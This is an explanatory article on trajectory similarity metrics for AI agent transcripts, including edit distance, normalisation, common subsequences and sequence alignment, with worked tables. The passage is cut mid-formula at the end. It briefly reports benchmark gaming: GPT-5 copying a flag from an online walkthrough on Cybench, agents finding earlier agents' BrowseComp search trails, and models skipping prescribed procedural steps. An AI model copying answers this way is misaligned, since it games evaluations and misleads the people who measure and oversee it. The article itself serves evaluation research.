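# Trajectory similarity metrics for comparing AI agent transcripts

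## What agent transcripts record and why two of them may look alike

A trajectory similarity metric takes the records of two AI agent runs and returns a number for how alike the runs were. Researchers use these metrics to compare how different models work and to look for signs that one developer trained its model on another's outputs. They can also test whether one agent followed a path that another agent had made public, but this is difficult because two agents with no contact may do the same things in the same order.

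### Agents, harnesses and transcripts

A language model takes in text and produces text. An AI agent is a language model that can also act. At each step the model writes a message, which may contain a tool call. A tool call is a request to run a named function with particular arguments, such as a web search with a query or a customer lookup with an email address. Software outside the model runs the function and returns the result, which the model reads before writing its next message. This loop continues until the model submits its work or the run reaches a limit on steps, time or cost. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that some runs take a handful of calls and others thousands of steps. Some runs also split into sub-agents or branches that work at the same time.

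The harness is the software that supplies the tools, the instructions and the loop. Kirgis and colleagues call it the scaffold and keep "evaluation harness" for the infrastructure that hosts a test and grades it. Anthropic's January 2026 guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, treats "agent harness" and "scaffold" as synonyms, and points out that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the harness and the model together. Two agents can therefore run the same model in different harnesses, or different models in the same harness, and the shared part may make them behave alike.

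A transcript is the full record of one run: the messages, the tool calls, what the tools returned and any reasoning the model wrote down. Many authors call it a "trace" or "trajectory". Hugging Face's documentation page *Session Traces Format* describes a simple file format for transcripts. The first line identifies the session and the harness, and each later line holds one message, with a role (user, assistant, system or tool) and its text. An assistant message may also contain tool calls, each with an identifier, a function name and arguments. A tool message repeats the identifier of the call it answers, so that a reader can match results to requests. Reasoning has its own optional field. In the page's example, a user asks what time it is. The assistant's first message contains no text, only a call to the function get_time with no arguments. The tool returns a timestamp, and the assistant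 then states the time in words.

The action trace is the ordered list of tool calls in a transcript, with everything else removed. For the question about the time, it has a single entry, get_time. Whoever builds the trace has to decide whether each entry includes the function's arguments or only its name. If it includes only names, two agents that each run three web searches for entirely different things have identical traces. The calls already form a single ordered list if the agent makes them one at a time, which some harnesses and task rules require. If the agent runs branches in parallel, the analyst has to impose an order.

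Even a full transcript can omit what the agent saw, which is the most important fact for a question about copying. Kirgis and colleagues note that an agent's input comes partly from the benchmark, the scaffold and the model's provider, which can make it hard to reconstruct exactly. If the harness inserted a set of steps into the instructions, those steps would never appear as a tool result, and an analyst with only the action trace would not know the agent had received them.

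### How one agent's path becomes readable to another

Most transcripts begin as private files. Claude Code, Codex and Pi, three coding agents, each save their sessions to a directory on the user's machine. Hugging Face's *Agent Traces* explains how to upload these files unaltered to a dataset anyone can browse, and warns that they may contain passwords, private code and personal data. Hugging Face's *Agent Traces on the Hub* (2026) announced the feature in April and suggested using it for debugging, comparing models and building training data. Benchmark operators have also begun to release logs alongside scores, including those of SWE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, which ask agents to repair real software, and Terminal-Bench, which gives them technical tasks at a command line. Kirgis and colleagues want this to become the default, with access controls where needed. The logs record attempts at the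 same tasks that people will use to test later agents.

Other systems store paths for reuse. Kim, He and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory*, built a repository in which "producer" agents deposit their runs and "consumer" agents retrieve them. The system cuts each run into short segments and indexes each segment by the task description, the few steps before it and what the agent could see at that moment. A consumer in a similar situation receives the steps the producer took next. Consumers succeeded more often and needed fewer steps on both ALFWorld, a set of household tasks played out in text, and WebArena, a set of tasks on websites. Kim and colleagues seeded the WebArena repository partly with publicly available benchmark runs by GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and they have published their own collection. The index holds only segments of successful runs. None of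 those runs solved a test task, although a test task could be of the same type as a stored one or use the same website, so a consumer could borrow a few steps at a time from related tasks but could not retrieve a complete solution to its own.

Written walkthroughs are a looser kind of published path. In late 2025 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched the transcripts of its own evaluations for cheating. In some runs on Cybench, a benchmark of security puzzles in which the solver has to find a secret string, agents had gone online for walkthroughs. GPT-5 downloaded one, searched its text for the format of the secret string and submitted the match. Human competitors and organisers had written these walkthroughs, but an agent's account of its own solution, posted in the same place, would be as easy to fetch. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar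 and colleagues, 2025) uses the term search-time contamination for cases where a search turns up the test question together with its answer. Such copying complicates any similarity metric, because an agent that copies the answer from a walkthrough skips the work the walkthrough describes, and its action trace may look nothing like the path it read.

Agents have also written directly for one another, as thousands did on a small public wiki in June 2026. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) reconstruct the episode in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*.

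The least obvious route doesn't require anyone to publish anything intentionally. Anthropic described it in March 2026, when it reported on its models' runs on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the open web but easy to check. Some commercial websites automatically create a lasting page for each search query, with the query's words in the page's address, and search engines can index these pages. An agent working on a BrowseComp question enters its guesses and partial formulations as queries, the sites turn them into pages, and a later agent with the same question finds those pages in its search results. The pages need not contain the answer, but they can reveal how an earlier agent broke the question into parts and which candidates it considered. One agent in Anthropic's runs inferred from such pages that several AI agents had searched for the same puzzle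 before it. Blocking individual addresses was not enough to prevent this kind of exposure.

However, a later agent whose searches match such a trail may have copied them from it or worked them out from the question, as its predecessor did. A BrowseComp question can be sensibly broken up in only a limited number of ways, so agents will tend to type similar queries even if they never see each other's.

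### Three explanations of resemblance

Two transcripts may resemble each other, as in the BrowseComp case, because of the task, because the two agents have a common origin, or because one agent's path influenced the other's. More than one of these causes can apply to the same pair.

A task can require certain steps of every agent that completes it. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of customer-service work with simulated customers, words each customer's instructions so that the shop's or airline's rules permit only one final state of the database. Every successful agent on a given retail task must therefore make the same changes to the database. To exchange an item, for example, the agent needs an order number, the old item, the new item and a payment method, which it has to get from the customer or from earlier lookups. The shop's rules also fix part of the sequence.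 The agent must identify the customer first, by email or by name and zip code, and must check that an order has arrived before exchanging anything in it. With these rules and only 15 functions available, two unrelated agents will share much of their action traces. They can still differ in extra lookups, because the grader checks only the final database and the information given to the customer.

Two transcripts may look alike because their models have a common origin, even where the task leaves a choice. Two runs of one model share all its tendencies, but they can still differ because the model samples its output at random. In the original τ-bench tests, for example, GPT-4o, now an old model, solved about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt but only about 25% on all eight attempts. Models from one developer share training data and methods. Models from different developers can also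 be related through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give an example from an item exchange in *When Agents Look the Same*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, both looked up the customer by email and later completed the exchange. GPT-5 also completed it, but went straight to the lookup by name and zip code. Each model worked on the task separately, so any influence of Claude on Kimi-K2 would have come through training. Yang and colleagues interpret the shared preference as inherited from Claude. One extra lookup is weak evidence for that, since similar training data or chance could also produce it, and their case rests more on their scores across many tasks. They also acknowledge that the choice of harness can affect similarity, so they used a generic one.

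The remaining possibility is that one agent followed the other's path, meaning that it read the path before or while it acted and acted differently as a result. Reading the path is not enough, because an agent may ignore it or do what it would have done anyway. If a model learned the path from its training data, the similarity belongs with common origin, even if the source was the same public file, because hiding the file from the agent during the run would not change its actions.

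Similarity is evidence that an agent followed a path only so far as the task and a common origin have been ruled out as explanations. Elementary probability gives the reason. Write S for the observed degree of similarity between a run and a published path. The weight of S as evidence is the ratio

P(S, if the agent followed the path) / P(S, if the agent never saw the path).

When the task forces nearly every step, a close match is likely whether or not the agent saw the earlier path. The ratio of the two probabilities is then close to 1, and even a perfect match is almost no evidence that the agent followed the path. The same is true when the agent runs the model that wrote the path and would have made the same choices without seeing it. To estimate the lower probability, that of a match without access to the path, an investigator needs runs of the same task by the same model in the same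 harness, with the path hidden. The similarity among these runs is the baseline, and whether a score of 0.9 is remarkable depends on it.

### An invented example

In this invented example, the tools resemble those of the τ-bench shop. A customer wants to exchange an item from a delivered order. Two tools find the customer's account, one by email address and the other by name and zip code. Three more return the customer's details (including payment methods), the contents of an order, and the variants of a product with their prices. There is also a calculator, and an exchange tool that changes the database. One agent has completed the task and published its path, R. Three other runs, A, B and D, complete the same task.

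| Run | Model | Had read R? | Action trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | the original model | wrote it | email lookup, name-and-zip lookup, order lookup, product lookup, exchange |
| A | left open | yes | email lookup, name-and-zip lookup, order lookup, product lookup, calculation, exchange |
| B | a different model | no | name-and-zip lookup, user details, order lookup, product lookup, exchange |
| D | the original model | no | email lookup, name-and-zip lookup, order lookup, product lookup, exchange |

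The agent in run B had not read R and used a different model, but its run still ends with the same order lookup, product lookup and exchange. Run D matches R exactly, although its agent had not read R either. Only the agent in run A had read R, and its run contains a calculation that R lacks. An investigator with only the four traces would wrongly pick D as the run that followed R.

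## Edit distance over tool-call sequences

Edit distance measures how far apart two action traces are by counting the changes that turn one into the other. The method comes from comparing strings of letters, where it is obvious whether two letters are the same. Tool calls are harder to compare because each has a name and a set of named arguments with values, so anyone computing a distance must first decide when two calls count as the same step.

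### Coding the steps

The simplest encoding keeps only the tool's name, as in the traces of runs R, A, B and D. This works well for a shop that has a separate function for each operation, but badly for a tool that does many jobs, such as the web search mentioned earlier. A coding agent that works mostly through a command line leaves a trace of "shell, shell, shell", whatever commands it runs. Adding argument names helps a little, because it distinguishes a search that limits the number of results from one that doesn't, but searches for unrelated things can still look the same.

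The next refinement is to include the argument values. Docs.rs' *shadow-diff*, an open-source program for checking whether an agent's behaviour has changed, encodes each call as the tool's name, the sorted names of its arguments and a 16-character hash of their values. Equal values give equal hashes, and any change almost certainly gives a different one. According to comments in the source code, the developers added the hash because the distance between two sequences of tool calls was zero when one run deleted the user Alice and the other deleted the user Bob, although a separate part of the program, which aligns the two runs, did detect the difference.

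A code that includes a digest of the arguments can miss real matches. Searches for "black trainers size 9" and "size 9 trainers, black" have digests as different as those of two unrelated searches. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) scored names and arguments separately and found that repeated runs of the same model agreed more on names (0.87) than on arguments (0.69). Much of the disagreement over arguments seems to have been harmless, such as "Alice" in one run and "alice" in another where the lookup ignores capitals. Agreement on arguments was not significantly related to task success. However, the argument score pairs calls by their position in the run, so one extra call near the start misaligns every later call. Some of the gap between the two scores may therefore come from the pairing.

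For coding agents, a class of command is often more useful than either a name or an exact value. For *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) collected about 154,000 runs and had a language model label the tool calls. The labels separate source code edits, tests the agent wrote and tests already in the repository. Classes also make runs comparable when two agents make the same edit under different tool names. This could happen because GPT models edit files best through a patch command, while Grok 4.20 did better when the harness provided separate viewing and editing tools instead of a combined one, as Gupta and colleagues found. These broad labels still preserved differences between models. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved the same share of one benchmark, but Opus turned to the repository's tests in the second half of its runs,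 while Gemini relied almost to the end on tests it had written.

Classes can also be too broad. *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents* (Ouajdi, Papotti and colleagues, 2026) sorts the tools of four quite different domains into six classes. It uses the classes to generate training tasks, where ignoring the subject matter helps. In the paper's example, an agent identifies a company, retrieves its financial statement and calculates its growth, which becomes Matcher, Retriever, Analyzer. An agent that identified a product, retrieved its sales and forecast demand could produce the same three classes. The distance between the two traces would then be zero, although the agents had worked on different tasks with different tools.

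The chance of such accidental matches follows from how often each code occurs. If a fraction p_i of all steps has code i, two steps drawn independently have the same code with probability

Σ p_i².

This sum is smallest when all codes are equally common. With ten equally common codes, it is 0.1, and two unrelated three-step traces are identical in about one pair in a thousand. With two equally common codes, they are identical in one pair in eight. If a single code covers 70% of the steps, two random steps agree at least 49% of the time, however many other codes there are. Agents don't choose steps at random, and agreement is even more likely when the task makes certain steps more common.

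Because every encoding introduces one of the two errors, the distance is worth computing under more than one. A match on the tool name "search" is weak evidence that two trajectories are similar, while a match on an eight-word query is much stronger evidence, unless the task supplied those words.

### The Levenshtein distance

Once every call has a code, the Levenshtein distance between two traces is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Suppose trace s has m steps and trace t has n. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i steps of s and the first j steps of t. Then

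D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j,

because it takes i deletions to reduce i steps to an empty trace, and j insertions to build j steps from one. When neither trace is empty, D(i, j) is the smallest of three totals:

- the cost of deleting the last step of s, which is D(i−1, j) + 1;
- the cost of inserting the last step of t, which is D(i, j−1) + 1;
- the cost of pairing the two last steps, which is D(i−1, j−1) if they have the same code and D(i−1, j−1) + 1 if they do not, since one then has to replace the other.

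The algorithm fills in a table row by row, and the bottom right-hand cell, D(m, n), is the distance between the full traces. Running time is proportional to m × n, so comparing two traces of a thousand calls each requires filling in only about a million cells. According to the *Non-Metric Space Library Manual* (2015), researchers in speech recognition and computational biology discovered this method independently.

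Here is the table for R, down the side, against A, along the top, with each tool coded by name.

| | start | email | name-zip | order | product | calculation | exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **start** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| **email** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| **name-zip** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **order** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **product** | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
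| **exchange** | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first four steps match, so the zeros continue down the diagonal as far as the product lookup. Moving one cell to the right inserts A's calculation and adds 1 to the distance. The two exchange steps then match and add nothing, so the final distance is 1.

Run B differs from R near the beginning.

| | start | name-zip | user details | order | product | exchange |
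|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **start** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| **email** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| **name-zip** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| **order** | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **product** | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| **exchange** | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The distance is 2, and there are two ways to reach it. One deletes R's email lookup, keeps the name-and-zip lookup and inserts the request for user details. The other replaces the email lookup with the name-and-zip lookup, and the name-and-zip lookup with the request for user details. Only the first pairs the name-and-zip lookups that both agents made, so finding the steps the runs shared requires looking at the pairing as well as the distance.

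### Dividing by length

An edit distance of 2 means little without the lengths of the traces. Fisman, Grogin and Margalit (2022), in *The Normalized Edit Distance with Uniform Operation Costs is a Metric*, discuss this problem in software verification, where researchers also write a program run as a string of symbols. They compare a pair of short strings, of six and five letters, with a pair of strings of a hundred letters each. The strings in each pair are four edits apart, but the long ones are plainly much more alike.

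A common remedy is to divide the distance by the length of the longer trace and subtract the result from 1:

similarity = 1 − D(m, n) / max(m, n).

This gives a similarity of 1 − 1/6 = 0.83 for R and A, and 1 − 2/5 = 0.60 for R and B. R and D have a distance of 0 and a similarity of 1.00, so D ranks above A even though A is the only run whose agent had read R. Even B's 0.60 comes partly from steps that the task may require. Counting tools that every successful model used inflates such scores, so Yang and colleagues exclude them.

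Dividing edit distance by the longer trace's length can break the triangle inequality, the rule that the direct distance between two points cannot exceed the distance by way of a third. The traces (search, open), (search, open, search) and (open, search) are an example. The second is one edit from each of the others, so its normalised distance to both is 1/3. The first and third are two edits apart and have two steps each, so their normalised distance is 2/2 = 1, the largest possible and more than the 2/3 by way of the second. Dividing by the sum of the lengths, or by the shorter length, can also break the rule. This matters when comparing many runs, because an investigator relies on the rule when sorting runs into clusters or arguing that a run is near a published path because both are near some other run. The *Non-Metric Space Library Manual* notes that violations are rare in practice when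 the lengths vary little. The defect is harmless when comparing only two traces.

Two alternatives avoid it. Marzal and Vidal proposed in 1993 to write the traces one above the other, with a gap wherever a step has no partner, and to divide the number of edits by the number of columns. Their distance is the smallest ratio that any such arrangement gives. For R and B, the arrangement that keeps the name-and-zip lookup has six columns and two edits, so the distance is 2/6 and the similarity 0.67. It was unclear for decades whether this measure obeys the triangle inequality when all edits cost the same, until Fisman and colleagues proved that it does. The other alternative, from Li and Liu, is

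2D / (m + n + D).

This also gives R and B a similarity of 0.67. But two traces of equal length with no tool in common have a Li–Liu distance of 2/3, and so a similarity of 0.33. Under Marzal and Vidal's measure, similarity is 0 exactly when the traces share no step, so a score of 0.33 means they share at least one.

### Partial credit for the same tool

An alternative to choosing between a coarse and a fine code is to give different edits different weights. Elkoussy and Perez (2026) do this in *AgentLTL* to train a model to follow procedures. AgentLTL is a language for writing rules about tool calls, such as a rule that every search must eventually lead to a citation. Half of the training reward depends on how well the agent follows the rules, a quarter on its final answer, and a quarter on the edit distance between its trace and a "gold" trace, the correct sequence of calls.

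The distance uses the recurrence above with a different substitution cost:

- 0 if the tool and the arguments are the same;
- 0.5 if the tool is the same and the arguments differ;
- 1 if the tools differ.

Each insertion or deletion adds 1 to the edit distance d. The reward is exp(−d), which is 1 for a perfect match and approaches 0 as d grows.

In the worked example, the gold trace calls tool_a with x = 1 and then tool_b with y = 2. The agent calls tool_a with x = 9, then tool_c with z = 0, and then tool_b with y = 2. The lowest-distance alignment pairs the two calls to tool_a, which adds 0.5, inserts tool_c, which adds 1, and pairs the identical calls to tool_b, which adds 0. The distance is therefore 1.5, and the reward is exp(−1.5), or about 0.22. Comparing only tool names would give a distance of 1, while comparing exact values with no partial credit would give 2.

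The weight of 0.5 makes calling the right tool with the wrong argument a smaller error than calling the wrong tool, but it does not depend on how wrong the argument is. "Alice" in place of "alice" adds as much distance as "bob" does, so the weights reduce the problem of fine codes but do not solve it.

The exponential also doesn't adjust for trace length. An agent that makes 50 calls and gets five of the tools wrong is 90% correct but receives exp(−5), less than 0.01. An agent that makes two calls and gets both tools wrong receives exp(−2), or 0.14. This did limited harm in training, because Elkoussy and Perez used gold traces of three to eight calls. The average distance reward rose during training from 0.30 to 0.78, the reward for a distance of about 0.25. But their test tasks need between 2 and 50 calls, and over that range exp(−d) would mostly measure task length.

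### Common subsequences and shared tools

The longest common subsequence counts shared steps instead of edits. The steps must appear in the same order in both traces, but other steps may come between them. R and B share four: the name-and-zip lookup, the order lookup, the product lookup and the exchange. Dividing by the length of the longer trace gives a similarity of 4/5, or 0.80, compared with 0.60 from the edit distance.

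Both measures compare the same two traces, so the difference in their scores comes entirely from the counting. R has an email lookup that B lacks, and B has a request for user details that R lacks. Edit distance counts these as a deletion and an insertion, and divides 2 by 5. The subsequence measure matches four of the five steps in each trace, so it counts only one step as lost. For traces of equal length, it penalises a step that happens at a different point in the two runs half as much as edit distance does, if the shortest edit is a deletion and an insertion. The two measures agree when one step replaces another in the same place.

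Order-blind measures go further and ask only which tools both runs used. Let S and T be the sets of tools in the two traces. Their F1 score is

2 |S ∩ T| / (|S| + |T|),

where the vertical bars mean the number of tools in a set. R and B each use five tools and share four, so the score is 8/10, or 0.80. R and A share five tools, from sets of five and six, which gives 10/11, or 0.91. Because a set contains each tool only once, ten searches count the same as one. The score would also remain 0.80 if B's agent had somehow made its calls in reverse.

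The following table applies the measures to the same three pairs. All of them use tool names alone.

| Measure | R and A | R and B | R and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − distance / longer length | 0.83 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 1 − distance / sum of lengths | 0.91 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 1 − Marzal–Vidal distance | 0.83 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 1 − Li–Liu distance | 0.83 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| exp(−distance) | 0.37 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
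| common subsequence / longer length | 0.83 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| F1 score of tool sets | 0.91 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The similarity of R and B ranges from 0.14 to 0.80 depending on the formula, so a reported score is of little use unless the report names it. All the measures rank the three runs in the same order. Any formula would put D first, because D's trace is identical to R's.

### Scoring agents against a correct path

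Researchers have mostly used these measures to grade agents. *CostBench* (Qian, Su and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can plan a trip at the lowest cost. Every tool has a price, and some tools combine several steps that the agent could also take one at a time, so it can finish each task in many ways. An algorithm finds the cheapest sequence of calls. The benchmark reports the agent's average edit distance from that sequence, the average when each distance is divided by the length of the longer sequence, and the share of runs that match exactly. Qian and colleagues credit the division to Li and Liu, whose formula, given above, is different.

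In one of their examples, the cheapest path has two calls and costs 83.40. The agent makes three other calls, which cost 84.33 in total. Turning the agent's trace into the reference takes two substitutions and a deletion, so the edit distance is 3 and the normalised distance is 3/3 = 1.0, the maximum, even though the agent finished the task and overspent by only about 1%. Edit distance measures how closely the agent followed the reference route, and a route that shares no steps with the reference can be almost as good.

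The best results show that an exact match need not mean copying. On five-step tasks, GPT-5 matched the cheapest sequence exactly in 95.5% of runs. The benchmark draws new prices for every task, so GPT-5 cannot have copied or memorised those sequences. It worked out the cheapest route from the prices, as the algorithm had. If somebody had published the algorithm's solutions beforehand, a detector that looked for identical traces would have flagged GPT-5 for copying in nearly every case. On eight-step tasks, the share of exact matches fell to 74.8%, which is still far too high for an exact match to be suspicious.

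In their study of synthetic traces, Ouajdi and colleagues measure agreement with a reference trace in three ways: the F1 score of the two sets of tool calls, the longest common subsequence divided by the length of the longer trace, and a score for matching the start of the reference before the first departure from it. They tested several versions of Qwen3.5, a small open model, on 200 tasks. A version they trained on complete outputs, including reasoning, scored 0.52 on set F1 but only 0.23 on the subsequence measure. A version trained without the reasoning scored 0.57 and 0.38.

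The first version made 6.7 calls per task on average, against 4.0 for the other version. Extra calls lengthen the trace and so lower the subsequence score, while repeated calls leave the sets unchanged. At least some of the gap between 0.23 and 0.38 is therefore probably due to the number of calls, though some may also be due to the first version choosing reasonable tools but putting them in the wrong order. Ouajdi and colleagues score the traces separately from the answers because several traces may solve the same task correctly.

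In all of this work the reference path is correct by design. A low score therefore indicates a mistake, or at least a detour, and a high score needs no explanation because a good agent should match the path. Someone investigating copying does have to explain a high score, and the published path may contain its own errors and detours. None of these studies compared agents that had read the reference trace with agents that had not, so their results can't establish what score would indicate copying.

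Elkoussy and Perez's experiments show that an agent can read a set of steps and still produce a trace that doesn't match them. Their prompts describe the procedure, so every agent had the equivalent of the correct path in view. One of their checks tests whether the agent's trace contains the whole gold sequence in order, possibly with other calls in between, which means the longest common subsequence must be as long as the gold trace. Without any enforcement of the rules, seven models passed between 11% and 69% of these checks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed only 15% but answered correctly 94% of the time. Elkoussy and Perez suspect that models take shortcuts when a procedure is laborious, for instance by making several calls at once instead of one after another. Low similarity is therefore poor evidence that an agent had not read a path, even one it was told to follow.

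### Short traces, retries and reversed rankings

Short traces allow only a few possible scores. If the longer of two traces has n steps, the edit distance is a whole number from 0 to n, so the normalised similarity has at most n + 1 values. In Qian and colleagues' five-step tasks, models averaged between 2.0 and 3.4 valid calls because one call could cover several steps. The tasks Yagubyan classed as hard took 3.0 calls. With three calls, the only possible similarities are 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, so thresholds of 0.7 and 0.95 both select only pairs of identical traces, which are common when traces are short. Averaging over many tasks gives a score that looks more precise, but it doesn't make the score for any single pair more informative.

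Longer traces have more room for differences, including ones the agent did not choose. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) examines what happens when the software between a model and its tools alters a call. Under one method of sending commands to Windows PowerShell, the damage usually began with the first tool call of the run, and the tool's parser usually rejected the altered command. Agents then rewrote commands that had been correct. Production sessions contained 306 such failures. Agents recovered from 162 of them by retrying, which took 2 to 8 steps.

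A few retries can give two very similar runs a low similarity score. If the exchange in run D had failed and the agent had needed four extra calls before it succeeded, the trace would have nine calls and a distance of 4 from R. Its similarity would be 1 − 4/9 = 0.56, below the 0.60 of run B, even though D's agent had made all of R's calls in R's order. If both runs use the same faulty software, retries may instead raise the similarity, because both traces contain similar retries that have nothing to do with either agent's plan.

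Qian and colleagues leave failed calls out of their path measures, which would restore D's perfect match if all the extra calls had failed. But in an investigation of copying, this could discard useful evidence. A failed call that appears in a published path and again in a later run may be better evidence of copying than any successful step, since the task gives an agent no reason to make it. Computing the distance both with and without failed calls is safer.

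The choice of normalisation can change which of two runs is closer to the reference. D's nine-call trace is four edits from R. A five-call trace that keeps two of R's steps in their original places and replaces the other three with unrelated tools is three edits from R, so it is closer by raw distance. After division by the longer length, the similarities are 0.56 for the nine-call trace and 0.40 for the five-call trace, so the nine-call trace is closer.

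Normalising the distance can reverse the ranking of two agents. On the eight-step tasks in *CostBench*, Qwen3-8B's average distance from the cheapest path was 3.20 and Qwen3-14B's was 5.56, so the smaller model was much closer. After normalisation, the averages were 83.2% and 81.3%, so the larger model was slightly closer. The ranking also reversed on the five-step tasks between GPT-4o and a simple rule that always picks the tool with the lowest cost per step.

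| Tasks | Agent | Average distance | Average normalised distance | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eight steps | Qwen3-8B | 3.20 | 83.2% | 5.3% |
| eight steps | Qwen3-14B | 5.56 | 81.3% | 1.6% |
| five steps | GPT-4o | 2.45 | 68.1% | 13.7% |
| five steps | simple rule | 2.20 | 74.7% | 10.8% |

The raw and normalised distances probably disagree for the Qwen models because the larger model made more calls, as it did on the five-step tasks, where it averaged 3.4 against 2.2. Raw distance counts every superfluous call in full, while normalised distance divides the total by the length of the longer sequence, which reduces the effect of extra calls. The exact matches don't settle which measure is better, since they agree with the raw distance for the Qwen models and with the normalised distance for GPT-4o. An investigator who chooses a formula after seeing the scores can therefore sometimes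 determine which run appears to be the copy.

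## Aligning traces that differ in length or order

Edit distance counts every extra call as a difference, and dividing by length only reduces the penalty. If an agent completes one job exactly as a published path describes and then starts another, comparing its whole trace with that path gives a middling score. Other ways of aligning sequences can handle the extra calls. Edit distance also penalizes differences in order, even when two agents do the same work in slightly different sequences. The usual remedy is to compare graphs that show which call used which earlier result.

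To see the first problem, suppose the shop adds a tool for reading its help pages. In a new run, E, the customer asks about returns, then requests the exchange, then asks about store credit. The agent makes nine calls: help page, help page, email lookup, name-and-zip lookup, order lookup, product lookup, exchange, user details, calculation. E contains all five steps of R in a row. Four insertions turn R into E, so the edit similarity is 1 − 4/9 = 5/9, or 0.56, which is lower than the 0.60 of run B, even though B lacks one of R's steps.

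### Global alignment

Global alignment pairs steps across the full length of both traces and leaves a gap where a step has no partner. It fills in the same kind of table as edit distance but adds up scores instead of costs. Let s(a, b) be the score for pairing step a with step b, positive if they have the same code and usually negative if they don't, and let g be the penalty for leaving a step without a partner. F(i, j) is the best score for the first i steps of one trace and the first j steps of the other. At the edges of the table,

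F(i, 0) = −g·i and F(0, j) = −g·j,

and everywhere else

F(i, j) = max { F(i−1, j−1) + s(a_i, b_j), F(i−1, j) − g, F(i, j−1) − g }.

The first option pairs the two last steps, and the other two leave one of them without a partner. The algorithm recovers the pairing by tracing back from the last cell to the first, noting which option was largest at each point. Biologists call this the Needleman–Wunsch algorithm. Edit distance is a special case. If a match scores 0, a mismatch scores −1 and the gap penalty is 1, F is the negative of the edit distance.

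With 2 points for a match, −1 for a mismatch and a gap penalty of 1, R scores 10 against itself. Against E, it has five matches and four gaps, so it scores 10 − 4 = 6. Against B, it has four matches and two gaps, so it scores 8 − 2 = 6. The two scores are equal, although only E contains all of R.

A different gap penalty can separate B and E. A detour of several steps may come from a single decision, so many biological programs penalize opening a gap more than extending it. If the penalty is 1 for the first step of a gap and 0.25 for each further step, E's two gaps of two steps subtract 2.5 in total and its score rises to 7.5, while B stays at 6. Even so, E's score would keep falling as its agent did more unrelated work. Global alignment suits two runs that attempted the same task from beginning to end.

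### Local alignment

Local alignment finds the stretch of one trace that best matches a stretch of the other and ignores everything outside it. This suits an agent that followed a published path for only part of its run. The standard method, the Smith–Waterman algorithm, changes the recurrence in one respect, which is that no cell may fall below zero. Tan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Reasoning*, use it to align models' written reasoning with expert solutions to competition problems. In the notation above, their version is

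H(i, j) = max { 0, H(i−1, j−1) + s(a_i, b_j), H(i−1, j) − g, H(i, j−1) − g },

with zeros along both edges. The zero lets an alignment start afresh anywhere, because a bad beginning can never drag down a good stretch that follows. The alignment also ends wherever its score is highest. The algorithm therefore looks for the largest number in the table and walks back from it until it reaches a zero.

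Here is the table for R, down the side, against E, along the top.

| | help | help | email | name-zip | order | product | exchange | details | calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **email** | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **name-zip** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **order** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| **product** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
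| **exchange** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 9 | 8 |

The score stays at 0 through the two help pages. From the email lookup onwards, each match adds 2, and the score reaches 10 at the exchange, the maximum for R's five steps. The last two calls lower the running score to 9 and then 8, but the alignment ends at the exchange, where the score is highest.

Dividing by R's highest possible score gives E a local similarity of 1.00. Run B scores 7 out of 10, because the name-and-zip lookup adds 2, the gap for the user details subtracts 1, and the last three steps add 6.

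Local alignment works only if pairing two random steps lowers the score on average. With 2 points for a match and −1 for a mismatch, this requires random steps to match less than a third of the time. If a single code covers 70% of the steps in each trace, random steps match at least 49% of the time, and each random pair adds at least 2 × 0.49 − 0.51 = 0.47 points on average. Extending the alignment then nearly always raises the score, so the "best stretch" grows to cover most of both traces. An analyst with such traces needs finer codes or a heavier mismatch penalty. Longer runs also offer more places for a chance match, so the baseline should come from runs of similar length.

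A simpler way to ignore unrelated work is to change the denominator of the common-subsequence score. Ouajdi and colleagues divide by the longer trace, which gives E 5/9. *GABench* (2026), a benchmark of graph-analysis tasks, divides the total length of the common subsequences by the total length of the reference traces, which would give E 5/5. But an agent that cycled through all the shop's tools five times would also score 5/5, because this score, unlike local alignment, doesn't penalize other calls between the shared ones.

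### Dynamic time warping

Speech researchers used dynamic time warping to compare recordings of the same word at different speeds. It leaves no gaps. Every step must have a partner, but one step may serve as the partner of several consecutive steps in the other trace. If c(a, b) is the cost of pairing two steps, the total cost W follows

W(i, j) = c(a_i, b_j) + min { W(i−1, j), W(i, j−1), W(i−1, j−1) },

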